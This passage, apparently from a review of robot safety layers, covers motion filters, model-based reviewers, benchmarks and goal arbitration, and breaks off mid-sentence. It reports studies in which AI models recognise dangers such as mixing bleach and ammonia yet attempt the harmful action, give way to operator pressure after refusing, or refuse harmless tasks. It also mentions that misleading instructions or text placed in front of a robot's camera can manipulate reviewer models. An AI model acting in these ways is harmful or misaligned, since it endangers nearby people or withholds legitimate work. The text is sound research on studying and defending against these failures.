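A robot that can check its next state in real time does not need the whole safe set. In model predictive shielding, one of the methods Kim and colleagues review, the filter simulates the task controller for one update interval and then simulates a backup manoeuvre from the resulting state. If the simulated robot satisfies every constraint and ends in a known safe condition, such as standing still, the real robot follows the task controller for that interval. Otherwise, it starts the backup manoeuvre.

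For the braking robot, this gives the same answer as Simplex, because the simulation only reproduces the stopping distance. Simulation is more useful when there is no formula for the backup manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre is to steer round a pillar into a side bay while carrying a swaying load, the filter can simulate it, and nobody has to work out in advance every state from which it would succeed.

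A safety layer can work even if the program that plans the manoeuvre is unreliable. In the design by Mehmood and colleagues, an unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the task controller's command and ends in a permanently safe condition. A decision module checks the sequence and, if it passes, stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last stored sequence. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the robot therefore always has a checked plan if it started with one. They also prove that the safety layer never interferes if the task controller's commands are always recoverable and both the planner and the decision module are ideal. In their simulations, F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks alone collided. With the checks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

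A predictive safety filter searches for a way out instead of testing a manoeuvre that someone else has proposed. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for a miniature racing car. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands that keeps the car on the track and ends in a known safe set, such as driving steadily near the centre line. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first command u₀ is as close as possible to the driver's:

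minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖².

If the driver's command is safe, the best u₀ is that command and the filter changes nothing. A solution must still exist at the next step, because the filter can reuse the rest of its plan and add a final command that keeps the car in the known safe set. This assumes that the car moves as the model predicts. Tearle and colleagues used the filter with human drivers and with a controller trained to imitate driving.

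*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out the main advantage, which is that the designer only has to construct a small safe set, because the planned sequence extends it. For the delivery robot, that set could be "standing still at least 0.2 metres from everyone", and the filter would find routes to it. A longer plan extends the set further but takes more computing, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that small errors matter more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

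### What delay and uncertain readings cost

All these calculations assume that the safety layer has the current state and can act on it immediately. Suppose the brakes respond 0.25 seconds after a laser scan. At 1.2 m/s the robot travels 0.30 metres in that time, which leaves 5 centimetres of its 0.35 metres to spare. The result is slightly worse with the γ = 4 filter, which allows an acceleration of 0.27 m/s². If the robot keeps that up for the 0.25 seconds, h falls to about −0.01. The robot will then stop 1 centimetre inside the margin, even though it stayed within the limit calculated from the scan.

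The designer can correct for a delay τ by subtracting the distance the robot will travel before it responds:

h = d − 0.2 − vτ − v²/3.2.

The filter needs its own, faster sensors because a learned model's images can be 0.61 seconds old. The robot would cover 0.73 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it has to spare.

A safety layer must also allow for sensor errors. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most methods for making barrier functions robust assume the controller knows the true state. These methods protect against disturbances such as a gust of wind, but not against a wrong reading. It is safer to require that the barrier condition hold for every state consistent with the evidence. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) sets the same requirement for a robot that has only an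 estimate of its state.

If the scanner's distance can be wrong by 5 centimetres and its speed by 0.1 m/s, a reading of 1.0 metre and 1.2 m/s is consistent with a true distance of 0.95 metres and a true speed of 1.3 m/s. In that state, ignoring delay, h is

0.95 − 0.2 − 1.3²/3.2 = 0.22 metres.

With γ = 4, the limit on acceleration changes from +0.27 to −0.51 m/s², so the robot must brake. The filter needs to check only this state, because a shorter distance and a higher speed always make the limit stricter.

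The largest uncertainty is often what the worker will do. The table below gives the fastest speed the robot's sensors may show when they put the worker 1.0 metre away:

| What the filter allows for | Fastest measured speed |
|---|---|
| Perfect readings, no delay, worker standing still | 1.6 m/s |
| Sensor errors and a 0.25-second delay, worker standing still | 1.1 m/s |
| The same, with the worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

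Assuming that the worker stands still is therefore a major safety decision, and so is assuming that nobody is hidden from the scanner. If a stack of pallets hides a side aisle 1.0 metre ahead, somebody could be about to walk out, and a filter that allows for this will slow the robot to a crawl at every blind corner. It may be better to move the pallets or fit a sensor at the corner.

To predict further ahead, the filter has to track a whole set of possible states over time. Computers usually represent this set as a simple shape, such as a box. If the true set is curved, the box also contains states the robot cannot reach, and the next step starts from this oversized box. Jäger and colleagues call this the wrapping effect. It makes the filter intervene too early, and the methods that reduce it are usually too slow to run on board nonlinear machines.

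Robust filters work only if the stated limits on error are correct. An allowance of 5 centimetres does not help if the scanner fails to detect a glass door. The robot still needs the sensor comparisons that detect such faults, and the filter needs a rule for responding to them, such as braking while the last good reading is still recent.

### Caution, computing cost and dependence on the model

The four designs divide the work differently between the engineers and the robot's computer:

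| Design | What engineers prepare | What the robot computes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup controller and the region where it works | One prediction and a yes-or-no check | Abrupt, and cautious if the region is too small |
| Control barrier function | A valid function h | The nearest permitted command | Finding h for a complicated machine |
| Reachability analysis | A grid of values for all states | A table lookup | Exponential cost, and stored values that go out of date |
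| Online backup check | A backup manoeuvre and a small safe set | A simulation or search at every check | Computing time, and reliance on predictions |

On simple machines, switching filters and filters based on barrier functions differ little in caution. Hobbs and colleagues simulated two of each on a machine much like the braking robot, and all four let it use a similar range of states. The barrier-function filters changed the command more smoothly but were slightly more cautious, because they began to act before the machine reached the edge of the safe set.

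Kim and colleagues found larger differences between three filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre. Besides model predictive shielding, they tested Backup CBF, which builds a barrier function from the simulated manoeuvre, and gatekeeper, which tries several times for switching to the manoeuvre and picks the latest safe one. In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car followed a clear lane, and the backup manoeuvre was to change lanes. The percentages show how much of the time each filter left the task controller alone, averaged over five trials:

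| Filter | Hallway: left alone | Hallway: reached goal | Hallway: computing time | Highway: left alone | Highway: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, checks run in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

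In the hallway, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket. They required the manoeuvre to be available almost immediately, so they rejected journeys that would have become safe a few seconds later. gatekeeper could check a plan in which the robot drove on for up to ten seconds and then reached a safe place, which could be the goal itself. On the highway, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear.

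Kim and colleagues prove that, from the same state, gatekeeper accepts every command that model predictive shielding accepts, as long as its search includes the next update. The size of the gap is less general than this proof, because it was measured in two simulated scenes where the backup manoeuvres were often awkward to reach. The gap would probably be smaller for a delivery robot that can simply brake. Dimitra Panagou, a co-author of the paper, also helped to develop gatekeeper.

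gatekeeper's advantage also depends on predicting further ahead. In the hallway its plans could cover 22 seconds: up to ten under the task controller and twelve for the backup manoeuvre. An obstacle in a simulation keeps to its schedule, but nobody can predict a warehouse worker for 22 seconds. The filter can also keep using an approved plan for several updates without repeating the full search, so a robot among people should repeat it whenever a new scan shows that somebody has moved. Near people, a short plan that ends in braking seems the better choice, even if it sometimes stops the robot needlessly.

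A safety check must finish on time every time, so average computing times can also be misleading. The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built for their wheeled robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, nearly 150 times as long. Even the worst case took less than a tenth of the time between commands. Worst-case times are harder to guarantee for methods that solve an optimisation problem or simulate many possible states, so these methods need a stored plan to fall back on.

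None of the designs can correct a wrong model by itself. Suppose a wet floor halves the delivery robot's braking to 0.8 m/s². At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop, so if it is 1.0 metre from the worker, it stops 0.1 metres away even if it brakes fully at once. Every filter that still uses 1.6 m/s² would calculate 0.35 metres to spare and let the robot continue. A residual test each time the robot brakes would reveal the error, and the safety layer should then use the lower figure until somebody dries the floor.

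## How can a robot refuse an action whose harm lies in its meaning?

Suppose a worker asks the delivery robot to empty a bottle into a waste bucket. The job is harmless if the bottle holds water, but if it holds bleach and the bucket holds acid, the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. The arm makes the same movement at the same distance from the worker in both cases, so a filter on distance, speed and force allows both commands.

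A more accurate model of the arm would not help. A motion filter computes its answer from the machine's physical state x and the command u:

allow = f(x, u).

Any function f of x and u gives the same answer for water and bleach if x and u are the same for both. The safety layer also needs the contents of the bottle and the bucket as input.

Semantic safety is the ability to avoid actions that do harm because of the objects involved, the people affected or the action's purpose, even when the movement stays within physical limits. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of handing a baby a toy or a knife. A designer can turn some of these dangers into ordinary constraints by listing them. But a warehouse with 2,000 products has almost two million pairs to check for reactions or contamination, and a list of pairs would still omit other dangers, such as a child who has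 wandered in.

### Prohibitions, obligations and formal logic

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an early safety layer of this kind in 2007, for armed military robots. His "ethical governor" sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon. It checked each proposal against prohibitions, which came from the laws of war, and obligations, which came from the mission's orders. It permitted an attack only if

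no prohibition applied, and at least one obligation did.

The default was therefore not to fire. On the delivery robot, a prohibition might rule out mixing bleach with acid, and an obligation might be an order to dispose of that particular bottle. Without an order, the robot would refuse to pour even water. Requiring an order for every action seems too strict for a warehouse but reasonable for a weapon.

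Other researchers wrote mission rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One such rule is

always (carrying acid → not in the food aisle).

Software can check every step of a plan against the rule, or generate a controller that obeys it. The check is exact, but it covers only the symbols. If the camera software mistakes acid for water, "carrying acid" is marked false and the plan passes. Somebody also has to foresee the danger and write the rule. Large language models have made this easier, because they contain much general knowledge about what hurts people.

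### Written constitutions and reviewing models

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it plans. The one in *Refusals That Bend* (2026) describes the robot's role and physical limits and gives 63 numbered rules. One requires the robot to report electrical hazards immediately to qualified humans, and another requires it to prioritise safety around humans and flammable materials. The electrical rule specifies a situation and a response, but the rule on flammable materials leaves most of the problem to the model, which must work out what safety requires.

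A planner may also overlook its rules, so designers often add a second model to review its plans. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, have one review the instruction before planning starts, each action before the robot begins it, and each pour or opening of the gripper just before it happens. The reviewing model receives the camera images, the recent actions and a written safety policy, and returns a safety score s between 0 and 1. The robot goes ahead only if

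s > τ,

where τ is a threshold. The last-moment review is useful because a release that looked safe when the robot picked up a cup may no longer be safe when it arrives.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs of each. General-purpose models acted as planners:

| Planner | Harmful runs, no reviewer | Harmful runs, with LEASH | Safe successes, no reviewer | Safe successes, with LEASH |
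|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The planners in the LEASH runs also read the safety policy, so the table shows the combined effect of the policy and the reviews. When the instruction itself was dangerous, the first review stopped about half the cases, and the two best-protected planners refused the rest themselves. On a real arm, four planners did no harm in 13 runs each, but that result is still compatible with a harm rate of up to 21 per cent.

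A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per review, and a task needed ten or more reviews, which added over 200 seconds to tasks that otherwise averaged 245. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a "decision model", which returns only a score or a choice instead of writing text. It added about 4 seconds per task. This largely solves the problem of delay for actions that can wait, such as pouring. However, the review cannot detect a hand that somebody puts under the bottle afterward, and LEASH does not monitor other hazards that arise partway through a long movement.

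### RoboSafe: rules as executable checks

*RoboSafe* (2025) turns the reviewer's judgment into short programs. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory that starts with eight examples, each of which pairs an explanation of a danger with a test in code. The model then writes tests for the current action, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs them. For the delivery robot, one might be:

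block if action = "pour" and held liquid = "bleach" and bucket contents = "acid".

Some dangers depend on the order of actions. At the start of a task the model derives rules for these from the instruction:

| Type of rule | What it requires | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | One action must come before another | Scan the label before opening the bottle |
| Obligation | One action must follow another within a set number of steps | Replace the cap within two steps of pouring |
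| Adjacency | One action must follow another immediately | Lower the arm straight after lifting a parcel over the aisle |

If a test on the current action detects a danger, the guard blocks the action. If the robot breaks an ordering rule, the guard inserts the missing step and then lets the task resume. An engineer can read the test to see why the robot was stopped, which is harder to learn from a safety score alone. However, the interpreter guarantees only that the test runs as written. The vision-language model both writes the test and identifies the objects, so if it labels bleach as "water", the guard lets the robot pour it.

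The experiments used three simulated household robots, all planned by GPT-4o. The averages show why a guard needs testing on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones:

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec, with hand-written rules | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe, a model that reviews each action | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

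The paper's main figure, a 36.8 per cent reduction in risk, matches the relative drop from 7.56 per cent with ThinkSafe to 4.78 per cent with RoboSafe. The difference on harmless tasks is much more impressive. On long tasks where doing steps in the wrong order is dangerous, the share of safe plans rose from 10 to 37 per cent, so most plans still failed.

*RoboSafe* reports that checking and carrying out an action took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guard. Calling a large vision-language model normally takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference, so the reported time probably leaves out part of the guard's reasoning.

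### ASIMOV: testing what models know about injury

A reviewing model can stop only the dangers it recognises. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise them, and *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its scenarios start from the records of about 100 US hospital emergency departments. One record describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. One model turns the record into a short scenario and proposes an action, such as telling the grandmother. Another model critiques the draft until it is clear and close to the original. Five people then answer the safety questions, and the researchers discard scenarios on which the five disagree too much.

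The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likely injury and its severity, and judge how an action would change them |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Recognise the danger and find the last moment at which a robot could prevent it |
| Constraints | 164 images, each with a stated limit | Point only to objects that the robot can handle within that limit |

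In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent at choosing the right injury from four options in written scenarios. They were worse at judging actions, which a reviewer must do. The top scores were 74 per cent for judging an action's effect on the risk and 66 per cent for judging the severity of the injury that remained.

Scores also fell when the models had to watch the danger instead of reading about it. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 27 per cent and GPT-5's by 40 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. On average, Gemini placed the last chance to intervene within 0.75 seconds of the human answer. At 1.2 m/s, the delivery robot covers 0.9 metres in that time.

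The models had even more trouble applying general knowledge to a particular robot's physical limits. A typical instruction says each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms, and nothing may exceed 20 kg. The model then sees a picture and points to what the robot may lift. Violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, and most of the best models' errors concerned the gripper's shape and type.

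Smaller models generally did worse. Two reduced versions of GPT-5 scored 5 and 20 per cent lower than the full model at naming the injury, and 17 and 19 per cent lower at recognising severe risks. Robots often need small models because these models run quickly on board. More reasoning time and training on worked examples of such reasoning both improved a model's use of physical limits, but more reasoning time also adds delay.

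Google DeepMind's newer robots use a reasoning model to direct a VLA. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to run the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to a reviewer's job than naming an injury is. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's July 2026 reasoning model beat its predecessor and other leading models on two other tests, one of following physical safety limits and one of detecting nearby people. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and restarted it once the area was clear.

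Google DeepMind does not offer this as a complete safety layer. Its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robot models for safety-critical work, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining a VLA with a reasoning model for semantic safety and with hardware-specific controllers for collisions and force. That division seems right, since the reasoning model and the controllers cannot replace each other.

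### The same skill, used safely and unsafely

The knowledge in a VLA's underlying language model does little to prevent harmful actions when no reviewer checks them. In the HazardArena tests, Chen and colleagues paired each dangerous task with harmless ones that need the same movements. A real arm run by the VLA π0, which had been trained only on harmless demonstrations, completed 46.0 per cent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. It handed over a harmless object in 89 per cent of trials and gave a dangerous one to a mannequin standing in for a baby in 82 per cent.

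In simulation, further training on harmless tasks made four VLAs better at dangerous ones too. A low completion rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. When instructed to insert an object into a power socket, the model NORA succeeded in 34 per cent of runs and VLA-Adapter in 36 per cent. NORA's lower rate reflected clumsiness rather than safety, since it reached the point just before contact in 62 per cent of runs, against 46 per cent for VLA-Adapter.

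Chen and colleagues then added demonstrations in which the arm approached the dangerous object and withdrew. On the real robot, dangerous completions fell to 0.4 per cent, with no loss on harmless tasks. This is a large improvement, but the added demonstrations came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike, so the models may have learned to recognise particular scenes more than to judge danger. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) proposes more generally that the acting model should first decide, on every input, whether to start.

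Danger is harder to detect when the objects are harmless and only the purpose is harmful. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave simulated robots ordinary kitchen tasks with a harmful reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They worded each reason in three ways, from implied to blunt. The VLA π0.5 completed 95 to 97 per cent of the tasks whatever the reason. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every task that came with a reason, even a harmless one, because it could not handle the extra sentence.

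Karne and Balaji also tested the instructions on three text guards, models that classify a request as harmful or harmless from its words. The guards flagged 92 to 98 per cent of blunt requests but at most 6 per cent of implied ones. With two of the guards, 95 per cent of the implied-harm runs ended with the task done and no warning. Human readers recognised the harm in 82 per cent of the implied requests, which suggests that most were not too ambiguous for people to judge, although the readers also misjudged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Resetting the guards' thresholds for robot instructions helped, but most guards had to flag about 10 per cent of harmless instructions before they let through fewer than half of the harmful runs.

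Adding camera images might not help, because a picture of cream cheese and a bowl doesn't show what the bowl is for. Images do matter when the danger is in the scene. Chen and colleagues' external reviewer caught 83 per cent of dangerous cases with text and images but only 24 per cent with images alone. With both, it caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away a wallet. People can also manipulate these models with misleading instructions or text placed in front of the camera.

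### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

Some robots identify a danger and still attempt the harmful action. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose models five unsafe instructions. The models refused 73 per cent of them as text requests, but only 18 to 25 per cent when controlling a simulated robot. On a real robot, six models that commanded the gripper's position refused 18 per cent of 612 trials. When told to pour bleach and ammonia into the same cup, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and still attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. Other failures were simpler. In a task that involved stabbing a baby doll, GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll or even as human-shaped.

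*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models on eleven tasks that combined benign instructions with a danger in the scene, and gave them the same information in every setting. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent when models advised an imagined robot in chat to 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm. Models had flagged the danger beforehand in 73 per cent of all unsafe episodes. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine and planned to mention this in its final report, but still poured the bleach.

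The increase in Alt's study came from three models whose developers publish their weights. GPT-6 Astra, which is not one of the three, acted unsafely in at most 10 per cent of episodes in any setting. Yet in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) found that the same model, while controlling a small arm, refused none of 15 harmful household instructions, including one to put a knife in a toy basket. It attempted all 15 and completed four.

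The software around the model may explain part of this difference. Grover's robot had to choose a movement at every step, and it could give up only through an option meant for goals it could not achieve. Alt's robots could speak to the operator or stop. Neither study tested the effect of these options alone, and the tasks differed too. But when Grover showed GPT-6 Astra the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. While acting, it had mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps. Nearly all its cautious remarks were about the arm's motion, such as not dragging the blade.

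Asking before the first movement therefore looks worth adding and seems to require few resources. The evidence is thin, because Grover tested one model on recorded images, and the instructions explicitly named the dangerous object or place. All 15 answers were correct, but that result is compatible with a true rate of 80 per cent.

A robot also has to maintain its refusal when an impatient operator objects. Alt had the operator object up to three times without adding any information about the danger. After first declining, models gave way in 10 per cent of chat episodes and 22 per cent of robot-control episodes, usually at the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes but gave way in 54 more. Alt suggests that operators should have to acknowledge the specific hazard to override a refusal, and that a separate monitor could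 check each pour against the laboratory's records. On the delivery robot, a barcode scan and a table of incompatible chemicals could block the bleach even if the planner had agreed to the request. The table wouldn't cover every danger, but it would handle the known ones without relying on a model's judgment.

### Refusing too much

A robot can score well on dangerous tasks by refusing almost everything, as ThinkSafe nearly did. In Alt's robot-control tests, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20 per cent of harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28 per cent, although some of these failures came from the simulated arm rather than caution. When there was a safe way to do a dangerous job in the scene, both models declined or asked a question in 84 per cent of episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way in 53 per cent.

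The problem seems to get worse when people are nearby. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks involving people. On the real arm, neither these two models nor Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon safely moved a cleaver around somebody's hand or handed over a small knife. In many of these runs, the movement never began.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Chen and colleagues' reviewer caught 77 per cent of dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones, averaged over the types of hazard. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that reviewer raises about 100 false alarms per 1,000 requests and catches less than one real danger. Workers would soon learn to dismiss its alarms. A designer can reduce the number of alarms by reserving the strictest review for actions that the robot cannot undo,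 such as pouring or handing over a blade, and by having the robot look for a safe alternative before it refuses. If the waste bucket might hold acid, the delivery robot can set the bottle down and ask which container to use.

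## How does a controller stop a minor goal from crowding out an urgent one?

Suppose the delivery robot has 12 per cent of its charge left when an order comes in. The delivery would use 6 per cent, and the trip from there to the charger would use another 9:

12 − 6 − 9 = −3.

The robot would deliver the parcel and then run out of battery in an aisle. A motion filter and a reviewing model would both approve every command, because the aisle is clear, the speed is moderate and the parcel is harmless. To prevent this, the safety layer has to veto the delivery goal rather than individual actions.

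A veto on an action leaves the goal in place. If the robot brakes for a worker while delivering a parcel, it sets off again once the worker has passed. A veto on a goal stops the robot from working towards that goal until conditions change, but the robot may still make the same movements for another purpose, such as driving down the same aisle to the charger.

The controller also has to make this check early. Suppose reaching the charger would take 4 per cent of the battery when the order arrives, and that this rises steadily to 9 per cent by the end of the delivery route. After a fraction x of the route, the robot has 12 − 6x per cent left and needs 4 + 5x per cent to reach the charger. The two are equal at x = 8/11. A controller that compares only the current charge with the current need would therefore let the robot drive nearly three-quarters of the way to the shelf, then send it to the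 charger with the parcel still on its deck.

### Testing a goal before the machine acts on it

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested such a check on a simulated car. The car's mission consists of checkpoints it must pass, a destination, areas it must not enter and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the car's state x and its mission progress z for the next H steps. It accepts the command only if

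x is in S_p and (x, z) is in S_m at every step,

where S_p contains the states that are safe for the vehicle and S_m those from which it can still complete the mission. Otherwise a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

The researchers injected faults into the commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or taking a route that used too much fuel. They ran each method 108 times:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
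|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Vehicle safety only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Present mission state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The vehicle-only monitors have zeros because they had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked only the present mission state is a better comparison because it had that information. It intervened about 30 times a run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Looking ahead one or two steps raised success only to 52 and 54 per cent. Looking four steps ahead raised it to 72 per cent, and longer predictions added almost nothing. The result also held for a learned controller, although each method had only 36 runs. The controller's success rate was 28 per cent without a monitor, 25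 per cent with a vehicle-only monitor and 75 per cent with the full monitor.

The benchmark injects the kinds of fault the monitor checks for, so 73 per cent is probably a favourable figure. The monitor also rejected up to 11 per cent of feasible commands when there was no fault, depending on how far it looked ahead.

In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had already started, and the monitor had detected the fault late or not at all in only 9 of them. A car that slows down in its lane does not return to a checkpoint it has missed. So a goal veto needs a replacement goal, because if the delivery robot refuses the order and stands still, its battery will still run out, though later.

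### Queues, interrupts and layers

Arbitration determines which goal the controller pursues next. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described several of the basic mechanisms. He was writing about people, who he assumed can attend to only a few things at a time, but a robot with one set of wheels has much the same problem.

The simplest mechanism is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one is finished. Simon gave two conditions for this to work. The goals must together take up only a small part of the available time, and each must join the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the body still has enough stored food to last through the search for more. For the delivery robot, suppose the trip to the charger can cost 9 per cent, finding a free charger 1 per cent, and the longest job it will not interrupt 6 per cent. The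 low-battery alarm then has to come at

9 + 1 + 6 = 16 per cent.

If the battery alarm came at 10 per cent, the robot could start a job that uses 6 per cent when it had 11 per cent left, and finish with too little charge to reach the charger.

Some needs cannot wait in a queue, so Simon proposed an interrupt system for them. While the main task runs, another process checks almost continuously for urgent conditions and can set that task aside. Each need has a threshold above which it interrupts. Simon also recognized that a strong stimulus that persists may keep interrupting the response to it. For example, a robot that restarted its route planning every time it detected a low battery might never leave for the charger. The alarm should start the response once, and after that only something more urgent should interrupt it.

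Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built arbitration into the connections between simple modules. His example of changing priorities was a robot inspecting a railway track, which must get off the track when it hears a train while keeping its balance. The bottom layer of his own robot avoided contact with objects, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore. A higher layer could replace a message going into a lower module, or discard one coming out, for a set time. The lower layers kept running, so if a higher layer produced nothing in time, the robot fell back on simpler behaviour.

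The wandering layer overrides the bottom layer's choice of direction, so the layers are not ranked by urgency with safety on top. The robot still avoids obstacles because the module that replaces the direction also takes them into account, and because the higher layers don't interfere with a separate signal that halts the robot before a collision. The designer decides at each connection which message takes priority, and one wrong connection could let exploration override safety. Brooks's robot ran for some hours without a collision, although he noted that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly".

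### How three minor goals defeat an urgent one

Another family of methods lets goals compete by strength. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) proposed a network in which each action has a numerical activation level, and actions raise and lower one another's levels. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) states the network's rules briefly. Sensor readings raise the level of actions that are possible now, and goals raise the level of actions that would achieve them, in proportion to each goal's strength. If the robot has already achieved a goal and should preserve it, that goal lowers the level of actions that would undo it. Actions also pass activation to others that would make them possible. The robot carries out the possible action with the highest level, provided it exceeds a threshold, and then resets that action's level to zero.

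In Maes's example, a robot's goal of sanding a board has strength 40 and its goal of spray-painting itself has strength 90. The delivery robot could raise the strength of "recharge" as its battery drains. This makes behaviour flexible, but strength only biases the competition between goals, so the most urgent one may still lose. Maes also reported that the network's five global parameters were sometimes very difficult to set by hand.

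Voting is easier to analyse. Each goal gives every available command a score between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies each score by its goal's weight, adds up the results for each command and picks the command with the highest total. This works well when the goals are compatible. For instance, if the robot can pass a pallet on either side, a vote lets it choose the side nearer the shelf.

Now suppose the charger is to the right and the battery is low. Recharging has a weight of 1.0. Three minor goals, each with a weight of 0.4, favour turning left: delivering a parcel, collecting an empty crate and scanning a shelf label. If every goal gives its preferred direction +1 and the other 0, the totals are

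left: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, right: 1.0.

The robot turns left and runs out of battery. With only two minor goals, turning left would have scored 0.8 and the robot would have recharged. The system could therefore pass all its tests and become unsafe months later, when somebody adds a harmless shelf-scanning job.

The urgent goal needs a weight greater than the sum of all the weights below it. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving cars, use weights of

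2^m,

where m is the number of rules with lower priority. If the three minor goals are themselves ranked, they get weights of 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7, and the urgent goal gets 8. Adding another minor goal at the bottom raises the urgent weight to 16. The method works because it counts each rule only as broken or kept. If the arbiter also multiplied by the size of each violation, a delivery that was 10 minutes late could score 1 × 10 and outweigh a 1 per cent shortage of charge, at 8 × 1.

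### Strict ranking

Strict ranking avoids the arithmetic by never adding goals of different rank together. In a task hierarchy for robot motion, a lower task may use only the freedom that higher tasks leave. Suppose the delivery robot is holding a parcel in place on a shelf while its base needs to move along the aisle. The gripper's speed is the sum of two others:

v_gripper = v_base + v_arm.

The higher-priority task requires v_gripper to be zero. The base can still move forward at 0.2 m/s if the arm slides backward at 0.2 m/s. After 30 centimetres the arm reaches the end of its travel, and the base has to stop. A weighted compromise would let the gripper drift a little so that the base could continue.

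Rulebooks apply ranking to whole courses of action. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, it could be the energy transferred to the person's body, so a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes to lower the score. If the rules are fully ranked, the car compares its options on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties.

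For the delivery robot with 12 per cent charge, a rulebook might compare these options:

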